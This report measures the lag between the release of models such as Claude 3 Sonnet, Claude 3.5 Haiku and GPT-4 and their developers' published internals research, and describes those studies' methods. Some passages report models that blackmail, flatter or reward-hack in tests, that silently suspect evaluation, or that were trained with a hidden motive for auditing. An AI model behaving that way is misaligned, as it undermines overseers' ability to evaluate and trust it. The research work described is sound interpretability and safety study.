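# How long after a language model's release its developer publishes research on its internals

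## What is the lag, and which dates define it?

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, sometimes publish research on what happens inside the models. Even the scientists who build these models cannot say exactly why a model gives a particular response, as Axios noted in *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024). The article covered a study by Anthropic, which makes Claude, of a model it was selling at the time.

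The publication lag is the number of days from a model's release to the first public appearance of a study of its internals. Developers replace their models quickly, so a long lag may mean that a finding describes a model many customers have already left. Among the early studies, the lag ranges from 78 days, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, to 450 days, for OpenAI's GPT-4. Each figure is the difference between two published dates, so it depends heavily on which dates are chosen.

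### What an internals study examines

A language model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training. The model splits incoming text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers each layer produces are the model's activations. An internals study is published research that examines a model's activations or weights. Research that only asks a model questions and grades its answers does not count.

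Raw activations are hard to read because each neuron, which is one number among the activations, helps represent many concepts, and each concept is spread over many neurons. Researchers call this superposition. *Unlocking AI understanding*, an Anthropic information sheet for general readers, compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which mostly mean nothing until they combine into words. The equivalent of a word is a feature, which is a direction in a model's activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons, that appears to stand for one concept. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can check whether a feature does what its label suggests by turning it up or down and watching the output. When Anthropic amplified the bridge feature, the model began to describe itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form.

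The tool that found this feature is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, write the reconstruction as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,W_i$$

where *x* is the set of activations at one point in the model, *F* the number of available features, *W<sub>i</sub>* the direction that belongs to feature *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* the strength with which that feature is active, and *b* a constant. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and its reconstruction, and it also penalises the total amount of feature activity. The penalty is what makes the result sparse, because the network does best when it leaves nearly every feature at zero. The largest of the three autoencoders in the study had about 34 million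 features, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on any one token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to about a third of it remained unexplained.

Anthropic's researchers draw attribution graphs to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not show. Each graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced one answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) build a replacement model, in which readable features stand in for many of the original neurons. They then run a prompt through it, trace the influence of each feature on the next, and remove the connections that matter little. Given a sentence that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The graph shows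 "Dallas" features feeding "Texas" features, which feed features that promote the word "Austin".

However, the graph describes the replacement model, so it describes the original model only approximately. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California ones, the model answered Sacramento. They report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

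A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic used to call these reports model cards. Its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* gives Claude 3.5 Haiku's knowledge cutoff and its results on reasoning, coding and visual tasks. Anthropic (2026) summarizes the capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards described in its newer cards. These tests mostly assess outputs, but a developer can also include research on internals in a system card. Because the card comes out with the model, the lag for that research is zero or close to it.

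### Why the developer usually has to do it

All of these methods need the model's weights, or at least its activations, but customers of a closed model can only send and receive text. Templeton and colleagues describe Claude 3 Sonnet as proprietary for safety and competitive reasons. Even their paper on its internals does not report the model's size, omits the units from some plots and uses a simplified tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

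For a closed model, the date the developer publishes research on its internals is normally also the date outsiders can begin to examine the evidence. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), for example, works through a medical diagnosis by Claude 3.5 Haiku but relies on an attribution graph from Lindsey and colleagues.

### The definition, with one case worked through

The formula is

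**publication lag = date of first publication − date of release**

with the result in days. Claude 3 Sonnet is the cleanest case, because the study itself contains both dates. Templeton and colleagues put the model's release at 4 March 2024 and date their own paper 21 May 2024. From 4 March there are 27 days to the end of the month, then 30 in April and 21 in May, which makes 78 days, or just over eleven weeks.

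Independent records support both dates. AIwire carried the 4 March announcement as *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). It presented three tiers (size classes within one developer's range), which were Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in ascending order of capability. Sonnet and Opus were available the same day, and Haiku was to follow. Willison (2024), a software developer who keeps a running log of news about language models, linked to the paper on 21 May. This second record is useful because the paper first appeared on Anthropic's own website, and the company supplied the date printed on it.

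Templeton and colleagues also state that they studied the exact model in production at the time of writing, a point that other studies can leave unclear. It was the finetuned version, which had the additional training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

### Which studies count

A study counts if it examines the internals of a named production model and comes from that model's developer. A production model is one its developer offers to customers or the public.

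The rule excludes a good deal of important work, including research on toy models. In October 2023 Anthropic's researchers showed that a sparse autoencoder could find readable features in a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer, and the Claude 3 Sonnet study grew out of that result. But nobody released the one-layer model as a product, so there is no date to count from. The same is true of other models trained purely for research. A paper that refers to "a production model" without naming it gives no starting date either.

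The report also excludes work by outside teams, because the timing of that work depends on when outsiders gain access to the model and take an interest in it, rather than on the developer.

This report counts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, separately from closed models, even when the developer did the study. Any competent laboratory can start studying an open-weight model on the day of its release, so a long lag by the developer matters much less to the public than it does with a closed model, where the public has to wait for the developer. A single average would combine lags that affect the public differently.

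### How the choice of date moves the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku has two plausible release dates. Anthropic announced the model on 22 October 2024 in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), which said it would be released "later this month". Anthropic's release notes for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models, list it as available on 4 November. Willison wrote that day, in *Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), that it had come a few days later than expected.

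Lindsey and colleagues published their study on 27 March 2025, 156 days after the model was announced and 143 days after customers could first use it. They give the release date as October 2024, which matches only the announcement. Availability is the better starting point because a model is not in production until customers can buy it, so the lag is 143 days. The 13-day difference is small relative to the total, but it would matter in a ranking of studies with similar lags.

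Using the wrong publication date can cause a much larger error. The lag ends when a paper first appears in public, wherever that is. Anthropic's researchers in interpretability (the study of model internals) publish first on their own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, but many readers look for papers on arXiv, a public server for research manuscripts. The Claude 3 Sonnet paper (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) reached arXiv only in May 2026, two years after it first appeared. Using the arXiv date would give a lag of roughly 800 days, ten times the true figure, although the arXiv copy still has the original date, 21 May 2024, at the top. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), on the geometry of a counting task, also appeared first on the website, in 2025, and reached arXiv in January 2026.

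Model names are a third source of error. Until early 2026, the full names of Anthropic's models ended in eight digits that look like a release date, as in claude-3-sonnet-20240229. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes the digits as a snapshot date, which identifies one fixed version of the model. The snapshot date can be the same as the launch date or up to two weeks earlier.

| Model | Date in the name | Available to customers | Difference in days (arithmetic) |
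|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 29 February 2024 | 4 March 2024 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 20 June 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 October 2024 | 4 November 2024 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2025 | 24 February 2025 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 0 |
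| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 October 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 14 |

The Claude 3 Sonnet study would have a lag of 82 days if counted from the date in the model's name. Starting with the Claude 4.6 generation (Opus 4.6 was the first, in February 2026), model names contain no date, so the release date has to come from launch records.

The digits are useful for telling apart two models with the same public name. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and an upgraded model, also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October. The launches are 124 days apart, so readers can't calculate the lag for a study of "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" unless they know which model the researchers studied.

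### What the lag cannot show

The lag does not show when a study began. Templeton and colleagues write that scaling up sparse autoencoders had been a major priority for their team since the one-layer result, eight months before publication. That work therefore began about five months before Claude 3 Sonnet went on sale. Because the method and the team were already in place by then, the 78-day lag does not measure how long it takes to study a production model from scratch.

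The lag also does not measure how long the developer had the model before releasing it. There is always some interval; the US and UK AI safety institutes, for example, tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The training cut-off sets a loose upper limit on the interval, because a model cannot be finished before the last of its data exists. Willison lists a cut-off of August 2023 for the Claude 3 family and July 2024 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, roughly seven and four months before their releases. Anthropic's researchers could have started work on the finished weights at some point in those months, but the public record does not give the date.

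The lag measures how long the public used a model before its developer, the only organisation able to provide an account of its internals, published one.

### Superseded, deprecated, retired

The lag matters more if the model has been replaced in the meantime, and a model can be phased out in several senses. A model is superseded when its developer releases a newer model in the same tier. Claude 3 Sonnet was superseded on the day Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, although customers could keep using the older model for another thirteen months. A new Opus does not supersede a Sonnet, even if it is better at everything, because customers choose a tier partly for price and speed.

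Developers announce the later stages themselves. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a deprecated model as one that still works but that the company no longer recommends. Anthropic names a replacement for it and sets a retirement date, after which requests to the model fail. Customers get at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. Anthropic also labels models "legacy" if they will receive no more updates and might be deprecated later. Legacy is similar to superseded, but it depends on the company's support plans and not only on the release of a newer model.

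A model's status can differ between platforms. Anthropic's dates apply to the platforms it operates, while Amazon sets its own schedule for Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version of Google Cloud's service that it manages. Using the developer's own dates keeps comparisons between models consistent.

A developer can publish an internals study after retiring a model, because retirement ends customer access without destroying the model. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term, and its staff can examine a retired model's activations for as long as the weights exist. Outside researchers can apply for continued API access to some retired models, including Claude Opus 3, but that access only lets them send and receive text.

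## How long did Anthropic's studies of Claude take?

Anthropic's researchers published at least seven papers on the internals of named production models between May 2024 and July 2026. The time from the release of the newest model in each paper to the paper's publication ranged from 78 to 351 days, with a median of 143. Several papers also include older models, for which the lag can exceed 600 days.

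Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku are the subjects of the first three papers: the feature study by Templeton and colleagues, the attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues, and the counting study by Gurnee and colleagues. Four later papers deal mostly with newer models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can detect changes to their own activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude to describe activations in ordinary English. The most recent paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*,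 concerns the small part of a model's internal activity that it can put into words.

| Paper | Model | Available to customers | Paper published | Lag in days (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 March 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 78 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 November 2024 | 27 March 2025 | 143 |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 November 2024 | 21 October 2025 | 351 |
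| Lindsey, on introspection | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 85 |
| Lindsey, on introspection | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 160 |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 2 April 2026 | 185 |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 7 May 2026 | 91 |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 | 204 |
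| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 November 2024 | 7 May 2026 | 549 |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 151 |
| the same | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 224 |
| the same | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 264 |
| the same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 280 |

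Each figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku would be 13 days longer if counted from the model's announcement in October 2024. Most of the publication dates come from the papers themselves, but two come from other sources. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the feed from the team's website, dates the introspection paper to 29 October 2025; only the later arXiv copy dates from 2026. The date for the last paper in the table comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers that links to the paper and is dated 6 July 2026.

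### Features and circuits

Templeton and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders, which had worked on a one-layer research model, would also work on a large commercial one. They trained three of them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They expected that layer to contain abstract concepts. They used the residual stream, the set of numbers that every layer reads and updates, because it is smaller than the activations inside a layer and so takes less computation to process. In trial runs, the training error fell roughly as a power law of the computation used, and they used this curve to decide how long to train the largest autoencoder.

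Larger autoencoders found more features, but a larger share of their features were dead, which the researchers defined as never active over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of features were dead in the smallest autoencoder, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. These percentages imply roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million working features, so the largest autoencoder was 32 times as large as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features.

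To check whether labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" were right, the researchers took about 1,000 examples of text that activated each of four features and had Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the same family, rate how well the text matched the label. The examples with strong activity all matched closely. Weak activity was less specific. For example, the bridge feature also responded a little to other bridges and nearby tourist sights. The features responded to pictures too, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. The researchers picked these four features because they were easy to label, and assessed randomly chosen features separately.

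Templeton and colleagues also found features connected with deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), security flaws in code and dangerous content. They warn against overinterpreting these features, because a model that represents the concept of lying does not necessarily lie, and they call the work very preliminary.

Ten months later, Lindsey and colleagues published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which they built a replacement model from 30 million features spread across all of the original's layers. The replacement is still partial. It copies the behaviour of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, directly from the original without explaining it. Whatever the features fail to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which the researchers cannot interpret.

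In their best-known result, the researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had initially expected the model, which writes one word at a time, to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

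To test whether these features mattered, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them and switched on a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the replacement model missed them or because Claude 3.5 Haiku does not always plan. They describe their cases as existence proofs and say that their selection of cases is biased towards what their tools can detect.

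Gurnee and colleagues also studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, and published their results 208 days after that study (arithmetic). They investigated how the model determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or source code. The model receives only tokens, which vary in length, so it has to track how many characters are already on the line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines and check whether the next word will fit.

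The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width. The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation among those averages, which formed a twisting curve in the space of those directions. The model in effect represents its running count as a position on this curve. Ten features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, the neurons in a mouse's brain that fire at particular locations.

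They tested the interpretation by making the model miscount. In a line that had reached 42 characters, they replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for some other count *c*:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{\text{original}} + \mu_c$$

Here *a* is the model's activation and *μ* is an average activation for a given count. Changing only the six directions altered where the model broke the line. When the researchers deleted the directions that carry the count, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions to count and for little else.

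Attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, compare the current count with the line width. A head rotates the curve for the count to line up with the curve for the line width at a certain offset, and it responds strongly when the number of characters left falls within a particular range. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the characters left. The model stores this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes it easy to separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

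Gurnee and colleagues give a much more complete account than most of the earlier ones, but it covers only one narrow skill, line breaking. They note that the geometric method takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard to apply when nobody knows in advance which quantity the model is tracking. Their paper came out 351 days after the release of the newest model it studied, the longest such lag among the seven papers. The lag probably matters less here than it would elsewhere, because even tiny language models can learn to break lines, which is partly why the researchers chose the task.

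### Introspection and emotion

Lindsey's introspection paper covers nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, more than any of the other papers. A model asked about its own thoughts can imitate the human descriptions of thinking in its training data, so Lindsey planted a "thought" whose content he already knew.

Lindsey first recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about" a certain word, then subtracted the average for other words. The result was a vector, a list of numbers that represents the concept. He added this vector to the model's activations while the model answered a prompt explaining that thoughts might be injected and asking whether it noticed one. He counted a trial as a success if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before the word itself had appeared.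 The last condition is important because a model that had already written "ocean" could infer from its own text that something was pushing it towards oceans.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, no production model claimed to notice a thought in any of 100 trials. To test whether the vectors simply push the model towards "yes", he injected them while it answered unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and it did not say yes more often. The model detected random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much greater strength.

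Failures were more common than successes. In one failure, the injected concept "ocean" affected the model's text, but the model did not report it. The model denied noticing any thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm.

In a second experiment, which did not ask the model to introspect, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model used its earlier activations, not just the text, to judge whether the word was its own.

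Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best overall at detecting injected thoughts, but among the other models, success was not strongly linked to general capability. Lindsey also tested variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, and some of these frequently reported thoughts that nobody had injected. He calls the ability highly unreliable and says the experiments are not evidence for or against models having subjective experience.

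The paper's lags vary widely because it compares models released at different times. The lag is 85 days for Opus 4.1, 160 for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 247 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 359 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 372 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 604 for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet (arithmetic). The older models were included for comparison, so their lags are a poor measure of delay. Lindsey states that he did the experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was on 29 September 2025. At least 30 of the 85 days for Opus 4.1 therefore came after the experiments had ended, which leaves at most 55 days after its release for running them (arithmetic).

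Sofroniew and colleagues studied one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and published 185 days after its release. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. That comes to about 205,000 stories. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, starting from the 50th token so that the emotion had time to become apparent, and subtracted the average across emotions. They then removed patterns that also varied a lot in neutral text.

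The emotion vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, the researchers changed only the dose in a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain, and the vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

Anthropic's researchers next looked at whether the emotion vectors influence what the model prefers. They wrote 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between them in pairs. From its 4,032 choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

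The correlation could have arisen even if the vectors had no effect on the scores, because the model may simply represent pleasant activities as pleasant. The researchers tested this by adding emotion vectors to the activations for half of the activities and leaving the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the altered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 emotions tested, the size of the effect correlated strongly (0.85) with the original correlation. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors affect how often the model engages in blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded to get a good score) in tests.

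The researchers call these patterns functional emotions and stress that the results don't imply that the model feels anything. They also found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, which may be the user's or a fictional character's.

### Turning activations into words

Every method described so far needs a person to look at features or vectors and decide what they mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to have the model do this itself. They start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training then rewards the pair for keeping the difference small:

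$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and *AR(z)* the reconstructed activation. The idea is that a description from which the activation can be rebuilt must contain much of the information in it. The researchers measure success as the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction explains. It was around 0.3 to 0.4 after preliminary training on summaries of text, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

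The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that people can't read. Preliminary training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language keep the text readable. Ensuring that the descriptions are true is harder. They usually get the theme right but often contain invented details, such as a phrase that never occurred in the prompt. The researchers therefore look for points that recur across several descriptions and check them with other methods.

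One such check came during pre-release safety testing of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. A mention of vodka in the prompt looked like a possible cause, but the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed it to champagne. The descriptions led them to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language.

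The researchers repeated the rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6 and found signs of the same planning. They edited the description of the activation at the line break, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house", then turned the edited text back into an activation and used the difference to steer the model. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time and some of the resulting lines were clumsy, so the description had captured only part of the plan.

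*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, gives figures for a use that matters more for safety, checking whether a model suspects it is being tested. Developers test models in invented scenarios, and a model that recognises the test may behave better. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs that the model suspected a test 16 per cent of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent in real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

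Nobody can check these percentages directly, because there is no independent record of what the model suspected. The low figure for real conversations is reassuring, since a method that flagged suspicion everywhere would have given a high figure there too. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote some tests to be more realistic, signs of suspicion became less frequent.

The paper appeared 91 days after the release of Opus 4.6, 204 days after Haiku 4.5 and 549 days after Claude 3.5 Haiku, the three models it covers at some length. The 91-day figure is the most useful because most of the case studies use Opus 4.6, but the work began earlier than it suggests, since two of the case studies date from testing before release. Claude 3.5 Haiku served partly as a test bed, a purpose for which a model's age hardly matters. Researchers had trained a variant of it to have a hidden motive, which caused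 odd behaviour such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and then set an automated auditor to find the motive. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 per cent of the time without them.

The July 2026 study also translates activations into words, but it does so by calculation, without training a second network. It asks of each activation which words it makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. The answer comes from a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in an output changes when each number in the input changes slightly:

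$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

In this formula, *h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>* is the activation at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and *h<sub>final,t′</sub>* is the activation at the last layer for the same token or a later one. Anthropic's researchers averaged the matrix over 1,000 prompts, which separates a general readiness to output a word from the effects of one prompt. They then multiplied an activation by the matrix and fed the result through the model's normal output step to get a ranked list of words. They call the method the Jacobian lens and the part of the activations it picks out the J-space.

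In one example, Anthropic's researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of the copied sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" at later layers and then "seven". None of this appeared in the output. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept, the concept showed up less than when they told the model to concentrate on it, but more than when they didn't mention it.

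A further experiment tested whether the words in the lens determine what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When "Soccer" was in the lens, they swapped it for "Rugby" and the model answered "Rugby". They then split the vectors for a range of concepts in two to test whether any representation of the concept would have worked as well. The part inside the J-space accounted for a median of 6 to 7 per cent of a vector's variance. Swapping that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. Swapping the lens vectors themselves did so in 88 per cent.

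The researchers compare the J-space to a global workspace, a term from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of its activity widely available for reasoning and speech. They take no position on subjective experience and point out that several features of the brain's supposed workspace have no clear counterpart in a language model. In its basic form, the lens can only find concepts that fit into a single token.

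*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports results for Sonnet 4.5 by default and was published 280 days after that model's release. The researchers confirmed the main results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and used Opus 4.6 for some further analyses. The lag for Opus 4.6 was 151 days, but quoting only that figure would understate the lag for most of the paper's evidence.

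### How the authors describe the models' status

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues wrote that Claude 3 Sonnet was "the exact model in production as of the writing of this paper". In March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues similarly described Claude 3.5 Haiku as "Anthropic's lightweight production model as of this writing". A reader of either paper on the day of publication could assume that the findings applied to a model Anthropic was selling.

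Later papers are less clear about whether the model studied was current. Gurnee and colleagues give only the name of their model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey calls all nine models in the introspection paper production models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, which customers could no longer use by October 2025. Lindsey adds in a footnote that the experiments predate Sonnet 4.5, so an attentive reader learns that a newer model exists. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues described Sonnet 4.5 as "a frontier LLM at the time of our investigation".

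That last phrase differs from the 2024 wording in two ways. It describes the model at the time of the research, a date the reader does not know, rather than at the time of writing. It also replaces a checkable fact, whether the model was in production, with a judgement about how advanced it was. The change is consistent with the longer lag (185 days against 78), but the two papers have different lead authors, and one phrase from each is weak evidence of a change in policy. Sonnet 4.5 could still have been on sale in April 2026 even though the paper does not say so.

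Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say which of their case studies began during testing of Opus 4.6 before its release. Theirs is the only one of the seven papers in which the authors place some of their research before the release date.

### How much of the series concerns production models

The seven confirmed studies of named production models all belong to the Transformer Circuits Thread. They make up about one in eight of the 55 items RSS Parrot lists in the series up to 6 July 2026, which also include essays, software and short updates.

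The share is low partly because production models only became a regular subject of the series in May 2024. The 22 items before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper are mainly theory, tools and experiments on small networks, and none of their one-line descriptions mentions Claude. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the series' index as it stood in March 2024, shows the same pattern, with titles such as *Toy Models of Superposition*. The series gained 33 items from May 2024 to July 2026. Thirteen of them are collections of brief updates, which Anthropic asks readers to treat like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting (*Circuits Updates*, 2025). The seven papers make up 35 per cent of the other 20 items (arithmetic).

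At least seven studies qualify. The descriptions of *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025) and the methods paper that accompanied the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku do not name a model, so these three may also qualify. If they all did, the share would rise to half. The methods paper would have the same lag as the Claude 3.5 Haiku study if it used the same model, because both came out on the same day.

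In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that over the previous year Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of that work is investigating incidents in which Claude did something it should not have, including exploits against real computer systems. Because these investigations start with an incident, the delay that matters to the public is the time from the incident to publication, rather than from the model's release.

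## How long did OpenAI, Google and Alibaba take?

OpenAI published a study of GPT-4's internals on 6 June 2024, 16 days after Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The two companies used similar methods, but OpenAI's lag was 450 days and Anthropic's was 78, because GPT-4 was a much older model.

The GPT-4 paper is *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024). OpenAI later published two studies of GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), looked for the features that make a badly trained model behave maliciously. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked for features with the opposite effect. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect misuse.

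| Study | Model | Model released | Study published | Lag (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 6 June 2024 | 450 days |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 18 June 2025 | 401 days |
| OpenAI, on helpful assistant features | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | December 2025 | 567 to 597 days |
| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | January 2026 | about 7 months |

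All of these are closed models. Google and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes Qwen, have also published research tools for their open-weight models, listed in a separate table below.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. From then to 6 June 2024 is 450 days, or nearly fifteen months.

OpenAI's lag was 372 days longer than Anthropic's because GPT-4 came out 356 days before Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's study came out 16 days after Anthropic's. The longer lag therefore doesn't show that OpenAI reached this kind of result much later than Anthropic. But by the time OpenAI published its findings, customers had been using GPT-4 for more than a year, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were already available as newer alternatives.

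The starting date is uncertain because OpenAI sold more than one version of GPT-4. The main text of the paper refers only to "GPT-4 itself", and OpenAI's summary of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), does not name a version. If the researchers used the update of 13 June 2023, the calculated lag would be 359 days. The paper cites OpenAI's original technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, which suggests the earlier date but does not confirm it.

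Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text. They took the activations from the residual stream about five-sixths of the way through the model, a point they expected to contain many features without being too specialised for predicting the next token.

Their main change to the method concerns how the autoencoder limits the number of active features. Anthropic's penalty on feature activity has a side effect: it pushes every feature towards zero, including those that ought to be strongly active. Gao and colleagues instead set the number of active features in advance:

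$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\right)$$

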